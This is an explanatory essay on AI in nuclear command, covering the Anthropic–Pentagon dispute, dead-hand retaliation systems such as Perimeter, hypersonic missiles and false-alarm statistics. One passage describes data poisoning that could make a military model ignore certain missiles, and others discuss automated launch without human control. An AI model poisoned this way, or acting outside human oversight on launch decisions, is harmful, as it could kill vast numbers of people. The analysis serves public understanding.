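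Much less is known about the other four nuclear-armed countries. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to explain how it commands them. Shanahan's article names no AI system in the nuclear command of India, Pakistan or North Korea, but these countries may still have built such systems, and their governments may have made statements on the subject.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

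In early 2026, a contract dispute gave outsiders some idea of where the Pentagon had been using language models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was the first large AI developer to supply models for classified military networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

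In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes much the same exchange, but with an intercontinental missile, and dates it to January.

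According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said the company had offered him exceptions for the missile example and for drone swarms. He said he turned them down because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. His account supports Anthropic in one respect, since it suggests that the company was willing to let Claude work on missile defence and that the argument was about who would set the limits.

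In Michael's version of the scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considered an automatic response low-risk because the interceptor would only hit an incoming weapon in space. His point about the interceptor is fair, but missile defence and nuclear warning share sensors, so a false alarm that triggers a harmless interception might also appear on the screens of the officers who advise the president. Michael wanted AI for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for it in the shield's command system.

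After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products. She told them to prioritise systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

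The order shows that the Pentagon thought Anthropic's products were, or might be, somewhere in nuclear weapons systems, but not that Claude was helping to run the weapons. The ban was broad enough to cover open-source code from Anthropic inside a contractor's software. A person familiar with Claude's military work told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*) that its main task was to go through and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Language models are therefore *fielded* for intelligence analysis, but their use in nuclear decisions is still *proposed* as far as the public record shows.

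Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that extended the deadline for the removal to 29 September. Four days before the new deadline, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, although a judge in California had ruled against the government in a related case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling concerns only one supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the Pentagon will probably keep using language models to read intelligence reports, with or without Claude.

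### The case for AI advice

McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. He wants the president to make the decision and AI to improve almost everything that leads up to it. In the present system, tired people interpret incomplete data and a president may have two or three minutes to decide. If software shortened the assessment by three minutes, the president would have about twice as long. That might be enough time to wait for data from a second sensor, or to decide to ride out the attack.

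AI could also prevent some false alarms. Technical failures have caused several, and a model that has learned how a sensor normally behaves might detect when it is broken. Machine learning suits this task because the sensors run every day and produce plenty of real data. Operators can also test the model by feeding it deliberate faults. Similar software could compare the heat from a suspected missile with recordings of earlier launches.

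The case for using AI for its speed is strongest in cybersecurity. An attack could spread through a command network before anyone understood what was happening, but software could isolate the damage and reroute messages. Leaders who trusted their communications to survive would have less reason to launch early.

Vaddi adds that better information might reduce the number of nuclear weapons a country needs. If American planners are unsure where a mobile launcher is, they may assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. If they knew its current position, a conventional weapon already in the area might be enough. But the same tracking would add to the use-or-lose pressure on the launcher's owner.

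### The case against it

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a model that judges attacks would have to learn from tests, space launches and simulations. An enemy could plan an attack to look unlike any of these, so even excellent results on past launches would not show that the model could recognise a real attack. Data is even scarcer for predicting how a foreign leader will react, since there are fewer cases to learn from and nobody can record what a leader is thinking.

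Officers also could not check the AI's reasoning in time. A large model's output comes from calculations with a huge number of learned values, and even its makers often cannot explain a particular result. Hays recommends systems that lay out their reasoning in simple steps, but he accepts that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

An enemy could use data poisoning, which means slipping misleading examples into the material a model learns from, perhaps so that it later ignores a certain kind of missile. Ordinary tests might not reveal the fault. Adding AI to protect a network therefore gives hackers something new to attack.

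Language models add the risk of confident mistakes. In February 2026, an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi cites it as a warning against acting on assessments that nobody has properly checked. It is still unclear how far AI contributed, so the strike is better evidence of the harm bad intelligence can do in a fast campaign than of a failure by any particular model.

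Software can influence a choice even when every fact it supplies is correct. For example, a president in a hurry might choose differently from the same set of options if "wait for confirmation" were listed first rather than fifth, after four kinds of strike. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop wanted more psychological research on how people respond to such differences.

They also questioned whether faster assessments would give the president more time to decide. If an assessment takes five minutes instead of ten, the president could use the other five to think, but advisers might expect an answer five minutes sooner. A speaker at the 2026 meeting argued that delay can be useful because slow contacts between diplomats give both sides a chance to calm down. Governments could also gain time without new software, for example by giving up launch on warning. This objection is more serious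 than the technical ones because better AI would not answer it.

The workshop separated good uses of AI from bad ones by whether people had time to check the output. By that test, predicting which antenna will need repair is clearly acceptable, and spotting a faulty sensor is acceptable if engineers can inspect it before a crisis. Ranking nuclear options while missiles are in flight is unacceptable because it leaves people too little time to check the ranking.

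### Why a ban on AI launch decisions is not enough

Even if governments keep a promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon, AI can still affect whether a person launches one. Shanahan's main argument is that the promise covers the danger that is easiest to recognise but not the less visible ones.

A language model could contribute to a nuclear attack without being part of the nuclear command system, even if people approve every step. For example, a model summarising reports from a foreign missile base might describe an exercise as preparations for war. An analyst with hundreds of other reports to read repeats the phrase in a briefing, and planners who see the briefing move a strike on the base higher up their list of options. When a satellite later detects a possible launch, the president's advisers remember the reported preparations and take the alarm more seriously, and the president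 orders an attack.

Shanahan thinks mistakes of this kind could build up as AI spreads through intelligence, conventional weapons and office software. Leaders may not know that AI had any part in what they are reading. He expects the problem to get worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks across several systems without instructions at each stage. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it matters how much AI influences the human decision, as well as whether a human makes it.

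The American commitment is wider than a ban on AI launches because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. But it requires only that a person be involved in those actions, as the analyst in the example was. The 2025 workshop noted that the governments that had promised human control had not agreed on what it meant in practice.

One reply is that this asks too much. Presidents have always depended on information selected by other people, who also make mistakes, leave out options and favour their own plans. No rule could keep AI out of everything that might affect a nuclear decision, including weather forecasts. Shanahan partly accepts this, writing that some of the effects may differ little from those of the past. But a president can ask a general why an option is missing, whereas if a summary has passed through several programs and offices, nobody may know the answer.

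He wants officials to disclose, rather than ban, any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants them to study now how AI in other systems could affect those assessments, because there may be no time to do so in a crisis. Disclosure would at least help advisers see which claims to check first. But it would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who copies one sentence from an AI summary may not consider the briefing AI-assisted, and the next reader has no way to tell.

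## Systems that would retaliate automatically

A surprise nuclear attack on a capital could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response, and an enemy who thought this would paralyse the country's forces might be tempted to try it. Automatic retaliation, often called a dead hand, is meant to remove that temptation by ensuring that the missiles launch whether or not the leaders survive.

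A government can get much the same effect by authorising generals in advance to retaliate if they lose contact with the capital. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear command specialist Blair (1993) reports that the United States had such arrangements from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders would not share that power with their officers, so they turned to machines.

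### The doomsday machine and the threat left to chance

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Kahn did not want anyone to build the machine, but used it to ask what people want from a deterrent. It is frightening and fairly cheap, and it would work even if a president lost his nerve. But nobody can control it, and a single fault would kill everyone.

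The machine makes the threat of retaliation more believable. Once an enemy has destroyed your cities, revenge saves nobody and may bring further attacks, so the enemy may doubt that you would retaliate. A machine would fire regardless. But it deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on a Soviet government that has built such a machine and not yet announced it.

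The American economist Thomas Schelling had a different answer, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still do things that might start one by accident. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to make him stop.

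If a country would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values in a war and 10 by backing down, backing down is the better choice whenever the risk of war is above 1%. The country making the threat runs the same risk of war. An automatic launch system could strengthen the threat in two ways, because its rules make punishment more certain and its possible faults make an accident more likely.

### How Perimeter works

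The Soviet Perimeter system is the nearest anyone is known to have come to a dead hand. Most of the public information about it comes from interviews with people who designed or ran it, and they disagree on an important point. The usual account has five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system. In Blair's description, the General Staff, the top military command, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. In normal times the system is off.
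2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by their light, radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure.
3. Other equipment checks the links to the General Staff. If they still work, and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without more signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the theory that somebody alive can give the order. This detail comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.
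4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast launch orders and codes to the surviving nuclear forces. Missiles in silos can then fire even if their own crews are dead.

A Soviet test on 13 November 1984 provides physical evidence for the last step. American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. Blair later learned from Russians who had worked on the system that the first was a command rocket. It relayed an order to a much larger missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka.

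The disagreement is about the crew in step 4. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said that the sensors would trigger the command rockets and that nobody needed to push a button. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) include his interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection prepared for the Pentagon. Nine months after that interview, Viktor Surikov told them the opposite. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's own advice and it "was never realized".

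Surikov's version has more support. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the Russian arms specialist Pavel Podvig, describes an early plan in which the leader would start a timer at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived in time. The planners dropped the plan because the order to stop might not get through. In the system they apparently deployed, a person in a command centre has to launch the rockets.

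Perimeter needs a human crew to carry out a launch, but the crew may not have much choice. Blair writes that the team is there only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", while IEEE Spectrum says the crew can decide whether to retaliate.

Perimeter's five steps need nothing more than fixed rules, but the most common legend is that AI runs the system. Ryabikhin (2019) repeats this claim as unconfirmed in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* and warns that most of what people know about Perimeter is rumour.

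### Did it make war less likely?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* gives another explanation, from the retired Soviet officer Valery Yarynich. Leaders who received a warning of attack could activate Perimeter and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, but if it was real, somebody would retaliate even if the leaders died. On this view, the system protected the world from hasty leaders by giving them a reason not to launch on warning.

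It is unclear how far Soviet leaders relied on Perimeter for this. Podvig thinks that from the early 1970s their main plan was to ride out an attack before retaliating, which fits Yarynich's account. Korobushin, however, said that his main objective had been to fire as soon as sensors detected enemy launches, and that a decision in Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If firing on detection was the real plan, Perimeter was only a backup in case that failed.

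### What Russia has now

The version of Perimeter with a human crew is *fielded*. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump on Telegram how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*.

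In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center published an investigation of a command bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. They concluded from more than two million documents that the Russian army had greatly expanded the bunker since 2018. According to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, the army bought over 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports both the claim that Russia reactivated the system and Podvig's objection to that claim.

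Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, answers that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never deactivated. He sees a major upgrade of the bunker but no sign that Russia has changed the principles of its nuclear command, and he considers it normal for a nuclear power to have a command system that can survive an attack. His reading is the more cautious one, because receipts for steel and cable show that the bunker is bigger but not whether the crew inside has more or less to do.

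### North Korea's law and Russia's torpedo

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 says that if an enemy attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan made in advance. The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole command of those forces. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, so the law is fairly clearly meant to warn that killing Kim would not protect Seoul from a nuclear strike.

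North Korea could carry out the law by leaving sealed orders with a few trusted officers. The law does not mention a machine, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has built sensors or software for the purpose, so as an automated system it is at most *proposed*. The law's loose condition is still worrying. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, but a conventional air raid or a cyberattack could meet that condition by endangering the command system. An officer who could not reach Kim during a power cut might have to guess whether the law applied.

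Russia's Poseidon often appears in the same discussions, though it automates navigation rather than the decision to retaliate. It is a giant torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a small reactor that is supposed to give it the range to cross an ocean. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that a submarine had released one and that the torpedo's reactor had started, so by Russia's account it is *tested*. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so Poseidon would have to steer itself for most of the journey. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take two and a half days to travel 6,000 kilometres.

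People would still decide to launch the torpedo. The danger is that the war could end while it was on its way, and it might be impossible to send it a command to stop.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond, perhaps to six minutes or less. They also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as it did and might agree to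 arms control.

Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list, and direct the forces. They stress that this goes far beyond a dead man's switch, since the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. They also admit that AI "is no panacea" and has failed many times, and say their main concern is the shrinking time rather than any one remedy. Five years later they renewed their call in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describing AI as a partial answer.

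*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) pointed out the American proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. But the proposal is more dangerous in one respect. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are very hard to mistake for anything else, while an AI that responds to incoming missiles would have to rely on warning sensors. A false alarm that would not trigger Perimeter could therefore start a war.

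Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that automating retaliation would add a lot of risk for the United States and bring very little benefit. He said that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to carry out an order to launch, while the United States trains its crews to obey a president's order and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. The political scientist Nathan Orlando accepts that an attacker who suspected an automatic response would be more cautious, according to RTVI's summary of his article in the journal *Survival*. He still opposes letting AI decide whether to launch, partly because he thinks that human doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable.

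Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative may be the best reply. A country whose submarines will survive an attack does not need to answer it within six minutes. Poseidon, which they list among the weapons that could outpace American command, would take days to arrive.

### Are automated threats more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea behind all these systems, that people take a threat more seriously when a machine will carry it out. Their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the second, he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does. Some respondents read that the decision to launch was his. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically and that Western intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. The members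 of parliament read both.

| Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them less willing to defy Putin? | Did it make them expect accidents more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying him, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | Yes | No significant effect | Yes |
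| 117 British members of parliament | No significant effect (0.56 points) | Yes, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale | No significant effect (1.61 points) |

In the first experiment, simply making the nuclear threat explicit also raised from 35% to 56% the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, and reduced support for defying Putin from 54% to 45%. Respondents became keener on military spending and less keen on nuclear disarmament, so a government that made such threats might face a better-armed opponent later.

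The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1% when the AI did, yet they were more willing to give way to the AI. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down.

This is modest evidence that automation would help a country that makes threats. It is weaker evidence about a dead hand, because Putin's imaginary AI responds to conventional attacks on an invading army, not to a nuclear strike on Moscow. The experiment also assumes away the hardest part, which is convincing the other side that the response really is automatic. A driver in a game of chicken can throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver, but a government has no comparable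 way to prove that its system is on and that it has not kept a secret override.

### Weighing the two risks

Suppose a country faces a 0.10% chance of nuclear attack each year. An automatic system halves this to 0.05% by deterring the enemy, but adds a 0.10% annual chance of a false launch. The total risk rises from 0.10% to 0.15% a year, or from about 4.9% to 7.2% over 50 years. The system is worth having only if the risk of false launch it adds is smaller than the reduction in the risk of attack, which is 0.05 percentage points a year in this example.

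Nobody knows any of these inputs. No country has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, and that record is compatible with a yearly risk of either 0.10% or 0.01%. Surveys can't show how far a dead hand would deter an actual government. The risk of a false launch depends on the system's design and on how often it is on. A government that activated it for only two weeks a year would avoid most ordinary malfunctions, but damaged communications and strange sensor readings would be most likely during those weeks.

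The calculation also leaves out Yarynich's point that such a system could give leaders the confidence to wait. If the country already runs a 0.06% yearly risk that its leaders launch by mistake after a false warning, its total risk without the system is 0.16%. If the system removed that risk, the total with it would be 0.15%. A tiny change in one guess could reverse the answer, so the numbers can't settle the argument, but they do show that someone who wants such a system would have to prove that it removes more risk than it adds.

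### Would any government hand over the decision?

The American military writer Peter W. Singer thinks the fear is misplaced. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer 2026, AI Frontiers) gives technical and legal reasons why governments will not let AI decide on a launch. An enemy could manipulate the AI's inputs, there is no nuclear war to train it on, and American law calls for a human in the loop. But Singer expects technology to advance and admits that governments can change or ignore laws. His main argument is that politicians who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge will not let it make the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are even less willing to give up power.

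Singer also thinks militaries have little use for AI here. They want it to find moving targets in a fast conventional campaign, whereas most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Perimeter only partly fits this argument. Soviet leaders guarded their power as closely as Singer would expect, but by Blair's account that was why they automated retaliation. They would not authorise generals to act without them, and a machine that only they could activate let them keep control until they died. Singer's technical objections do not apply to Perimeter either, because a system that checks for explosions and a dead telephone line needs no training data.

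On the other hand, the same leaders apparently rejected a design for a fully automatic trigger that senior officials had approved, and they did so in the 1980s, when they seriously feared an American first strike. This is good evidence for Singer's view that governments will keep a person somewhere in the process, even if that person is a duty officer in a bunker with a few switches. Fully automatic retaliation is still only a proposal, unless Korobushin's account is true.

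## Hypersonic missiles launched on a satellite's signal

In the third scenario, hypersonic missiles launch without a human decision when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket launch, whereas Perimeter requires nuclear explosions. Armed forces have both the satellites and the missiles, but there is no public evidence that any country has connected them without people in between. Weapons that already fire automatically are defensive, though the interceptors that the United States plans to put in orbit would greatly expand the use of automatic firing.

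### What is new about hypersonic missiles

A rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then separates and glides to its target without power. A hypersonic cruise missile flies low through the atmosphere, powered by its own engine for much of the way, as Wright explains in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (2025).

The warheads of long-range ballistic missiles have flown at more than five times the speed of sound since the 1950s, and they are often faster than hypersonic gliders, so speed is not what makes the gliders new, despite their name. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same simulated rocket. The glider begins its glide about ten minutes after launch, at a height of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second, and air resistance then slows it down. A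 glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres, while a ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space, where almost nothing slows it.

The glider takes a shorter path than a ballistic missile on its most efficient course, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, so over intercontinental distances the glider arrives slightly earlier. But it arrives later than a ballistic missile on a "depressed", or flattened, trajectory.

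Shorter flights leave very little time in any case. A glider that averages 2 kilometres per second, between six and seven times the speed of sound, covers 1,500 kilometres in 12.5 minutes. An ordinary ballistic missile takes about ten minutes to travel the same distance, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes.

Gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads and can change course. The curve of the Earth hides a glider from ground radar for most of its flight. A defender who tracks a ballistic warhead can calculate where it will land, but a glider might turn towards a different city or base, so the defender doesn't know where to send interceptors or what the attacker is trying to destroy.

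A glider that banks to turn loses lift, sinks into denser air and slows down. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, find that gliders must stay fast to evade the best defences that work inside the atmosphere. They also compare gliders with an older alternative, ballistic warheads that can manoeuvre as they come down. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a former acting US Navy secretary who thought hypersonic weapons could "pose an existential threat". It also reports the counterargument that Russia and China could already hit the United States with ballistic missiles, so another way of delivering a nuclear warhead changes little.

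### Who has them

Most entries below come from Arie (2026), in *Latest Trends in Hypersonic Weapons*, a survey for a Japanese defence ministry institute, and from the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025).

| Country | Main weapons | Readiness in late 2026 | Combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider on a long-range missile; Zircon, a cruise missile fired from ships; Kinzhal, a manoeuvring ballistic missile fired from aircraft | *Fielded* | Kinzhal in Ukraine, and Zircon too according to Ukraine |
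| China | DF-17, a missile with a glider and a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres; several newer types shown at a parade in September 2025 | DF-17 *fielded* | None known |
| United States | Dark Eagle, a conventionally armed glider fired from trailers | *Fielded*, according to the army | None known |
| Iran | Fattah-1 and Fattah-2 | *Fielded*, according to Iran | Both, according to Iran |
| North Korea | Hwasong-8, a glider | *Tested* | None known |
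| France and India | A French glider and an Indian cruise missile | *Tested* | None known |

The most recent of these missiles is the American Dark Eagle. On 19 November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said that the first battery was ready for use worldwide, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that it was not yet fully in service, and Lozano replied that the situation changes quickly. The missile flew successfully from Cape Canaveral in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported the same month that the Pentagon's testers would not be able to judge its effectiveness in combat until early 2027.

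The battery has four launchers with two missiles each. It is based in Washington state, according to El Cronista's *United States completes deployment of its new hypersonic missile* (2026), and the missile's range is about 2,775 kilometres, so the battery would have to move abroad to threaten Russia or China. The army practised such a move in Australia in 2025.

Hypersonic missiles have a modest combat record. Arie reports that Ukraine made the Kinzhal less accurate by jamming its satellite navigation and feeding it false signals. Iran said it first used the Fattah-2 in combat in March 2026, but The Zambian Observer's *Iran Claims First Combat Use of Fattah-2 Hypersonic Missile* (2026) notes that independent confirmation is limited. None of these accounts suggests that a missile launched automatically.

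More countries may soon have such weapons. Arie cites reports that a private Chinese company has developed a cheap hypersonic missile with a heat-resistant coating made partly of foamed cement. Neighbouring countries that bought it would have even less time to respond to each other's attacks than the great powers do.

### From the heat of a launch to a confirmed attack

A warning satellite detects the plume of hot gas behind a rocket. The older American satellites, from the Defense Support Program, scan the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds. They measure a narrow band of infrared light that the atmosphere mostly absorbs, so little heat from the ground reaches them and a rising rocket stands out. In the 1991 Gulf War they routinely detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles. A newer system, SBIRS, probably checks the same spot about once a second.

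The satellite sends its data to a ground station, where software filters out known sources of heat and compares what remains with earlier launches. After several readings, the software can estimate where the rocket took off, which way it is going and roughly what type it is. Officers check whether the satellite is working and whether another has detected the same thing, then report to their commanders. They can't tell from the heat whether the warhead is nuclear, which is one of the problems of entanglement.

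Experts disagree about how well satellites can follow a glider after its rocket burns out. Tracy and Wright calculate that the older satellites could detect a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second for 19 minutes, because air friction would keep it hot enough. Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief quoted in Sayler's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024), said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites in high orbit normally track. Both could be right, because a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be visible.

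Gliders are much harder for satellites to detect at lower speeds. In Tracy and Wright's model, the older satellites can detect the glider until it slows to 3.5 kilometres per second, and a newer system like SBIRS can detect it down to 1.6. A similar glider on the 12.5-minute flight, averaging 2 kilometres per second, would be too dim for the older satellites and only just bright enough for the newer ones.

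Independent confirmation usually comes from ground radar, which can detect a ballistic missile from far away because it climbs so high. A glider flies lower and may appear only in the last few hundred kilometres. If radar detects it 500 kilometres from its target, a glider travelling at 2 kilometres per second will arrive in just over four minutes. On the 12.5-minute flight, the satellite alarm would come within about the first minute, but radar confirmation would come more than eight minutes after launch. An attacker might also avoid the main American warning radars, which face north, by sending a glider over the South Pole. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glider that first went into orbit, which might make such an attack possible.

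The low flight of hypersonic gliders is a bigger problem for warning than their speed. It delays detection by a second sensor, and a signal from only one sensor is weak evidence of an attack.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that each day there is a one-in-a-million chance of a real attack and a one-in-10,000 chance that a satellite falsely reports one. Suppose also that the satellite never misses a real attack. Then the chance that an alarm is real is

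P = p / (p + f)

where p is the daily chance of an attack and f the daily chance of a false alarm. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. The satellite would be right on 99.99% of peaceful days and still be wrong 99% of the time when it raised an alarm.

If a second sensor had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, it would wrongly confirm only one of the 10,000 false alarms. Of the 101 alarms on which both sensors agreed, 100 would be real, or about 99%.

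However, some errors affect both sensors. A rocket carrying a scientific instrument produces real heat and radar echoes. A fault in the computer that combines the two reports can make both seem to show an attack. The table shows how much even a few shared errors matter, and how often a launcher that needed no human approval would fire by mistake.

| What triggers the launcher | Chance that the alarm is real | Average time between mistaken launches |
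|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 27 years |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 99% | 270,000 years |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 50% | 2,700 years |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 9% | 270 years |

If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from a single satellite is real about 91% of the time. Leaders are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, as long as they have judged the danger correctly. If they put the daily chance of an attack at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the true figure is only 9%.

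False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because armed forces launch more missiles, jam each other's equipment and damage sensors. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000 as well, the 91% falls to 50%. A launcher set to fire on an alarm would take this into account only if somebody had programmed it to, and the programmer would have had to estimate the chance of an attack in advance.

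### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the computers that handled real warnings. Missiles from submarines off the coast could have landed in about ten minutes. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft meant to carry the president in a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected anything, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

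On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force showed two incoming missiles, and soon 220. If they had been real, the first might again have landed within about ten minutes. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason, the screens at different headquarters did not match, and the sensors themselves showed no attack. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that passed warnings between headquarters. That equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. During either this false alarm or the earlier one (accounts differ), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he learned that there was no attack.

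In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false reports. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he did not trust the new system. Radar had found nothing either, although it was too early for radar to detect missiles coming from America.

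Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He had no power to launch anything, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a nuclear war. But if he had reported an attack, the report would have reached a nervous leadership less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crew. To them the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. They had about ten minutes at most before it could hit. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radar showed that the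 rocket was heading away from Russia. How seriously Yeltsin and his generals took the alarm is disputed.

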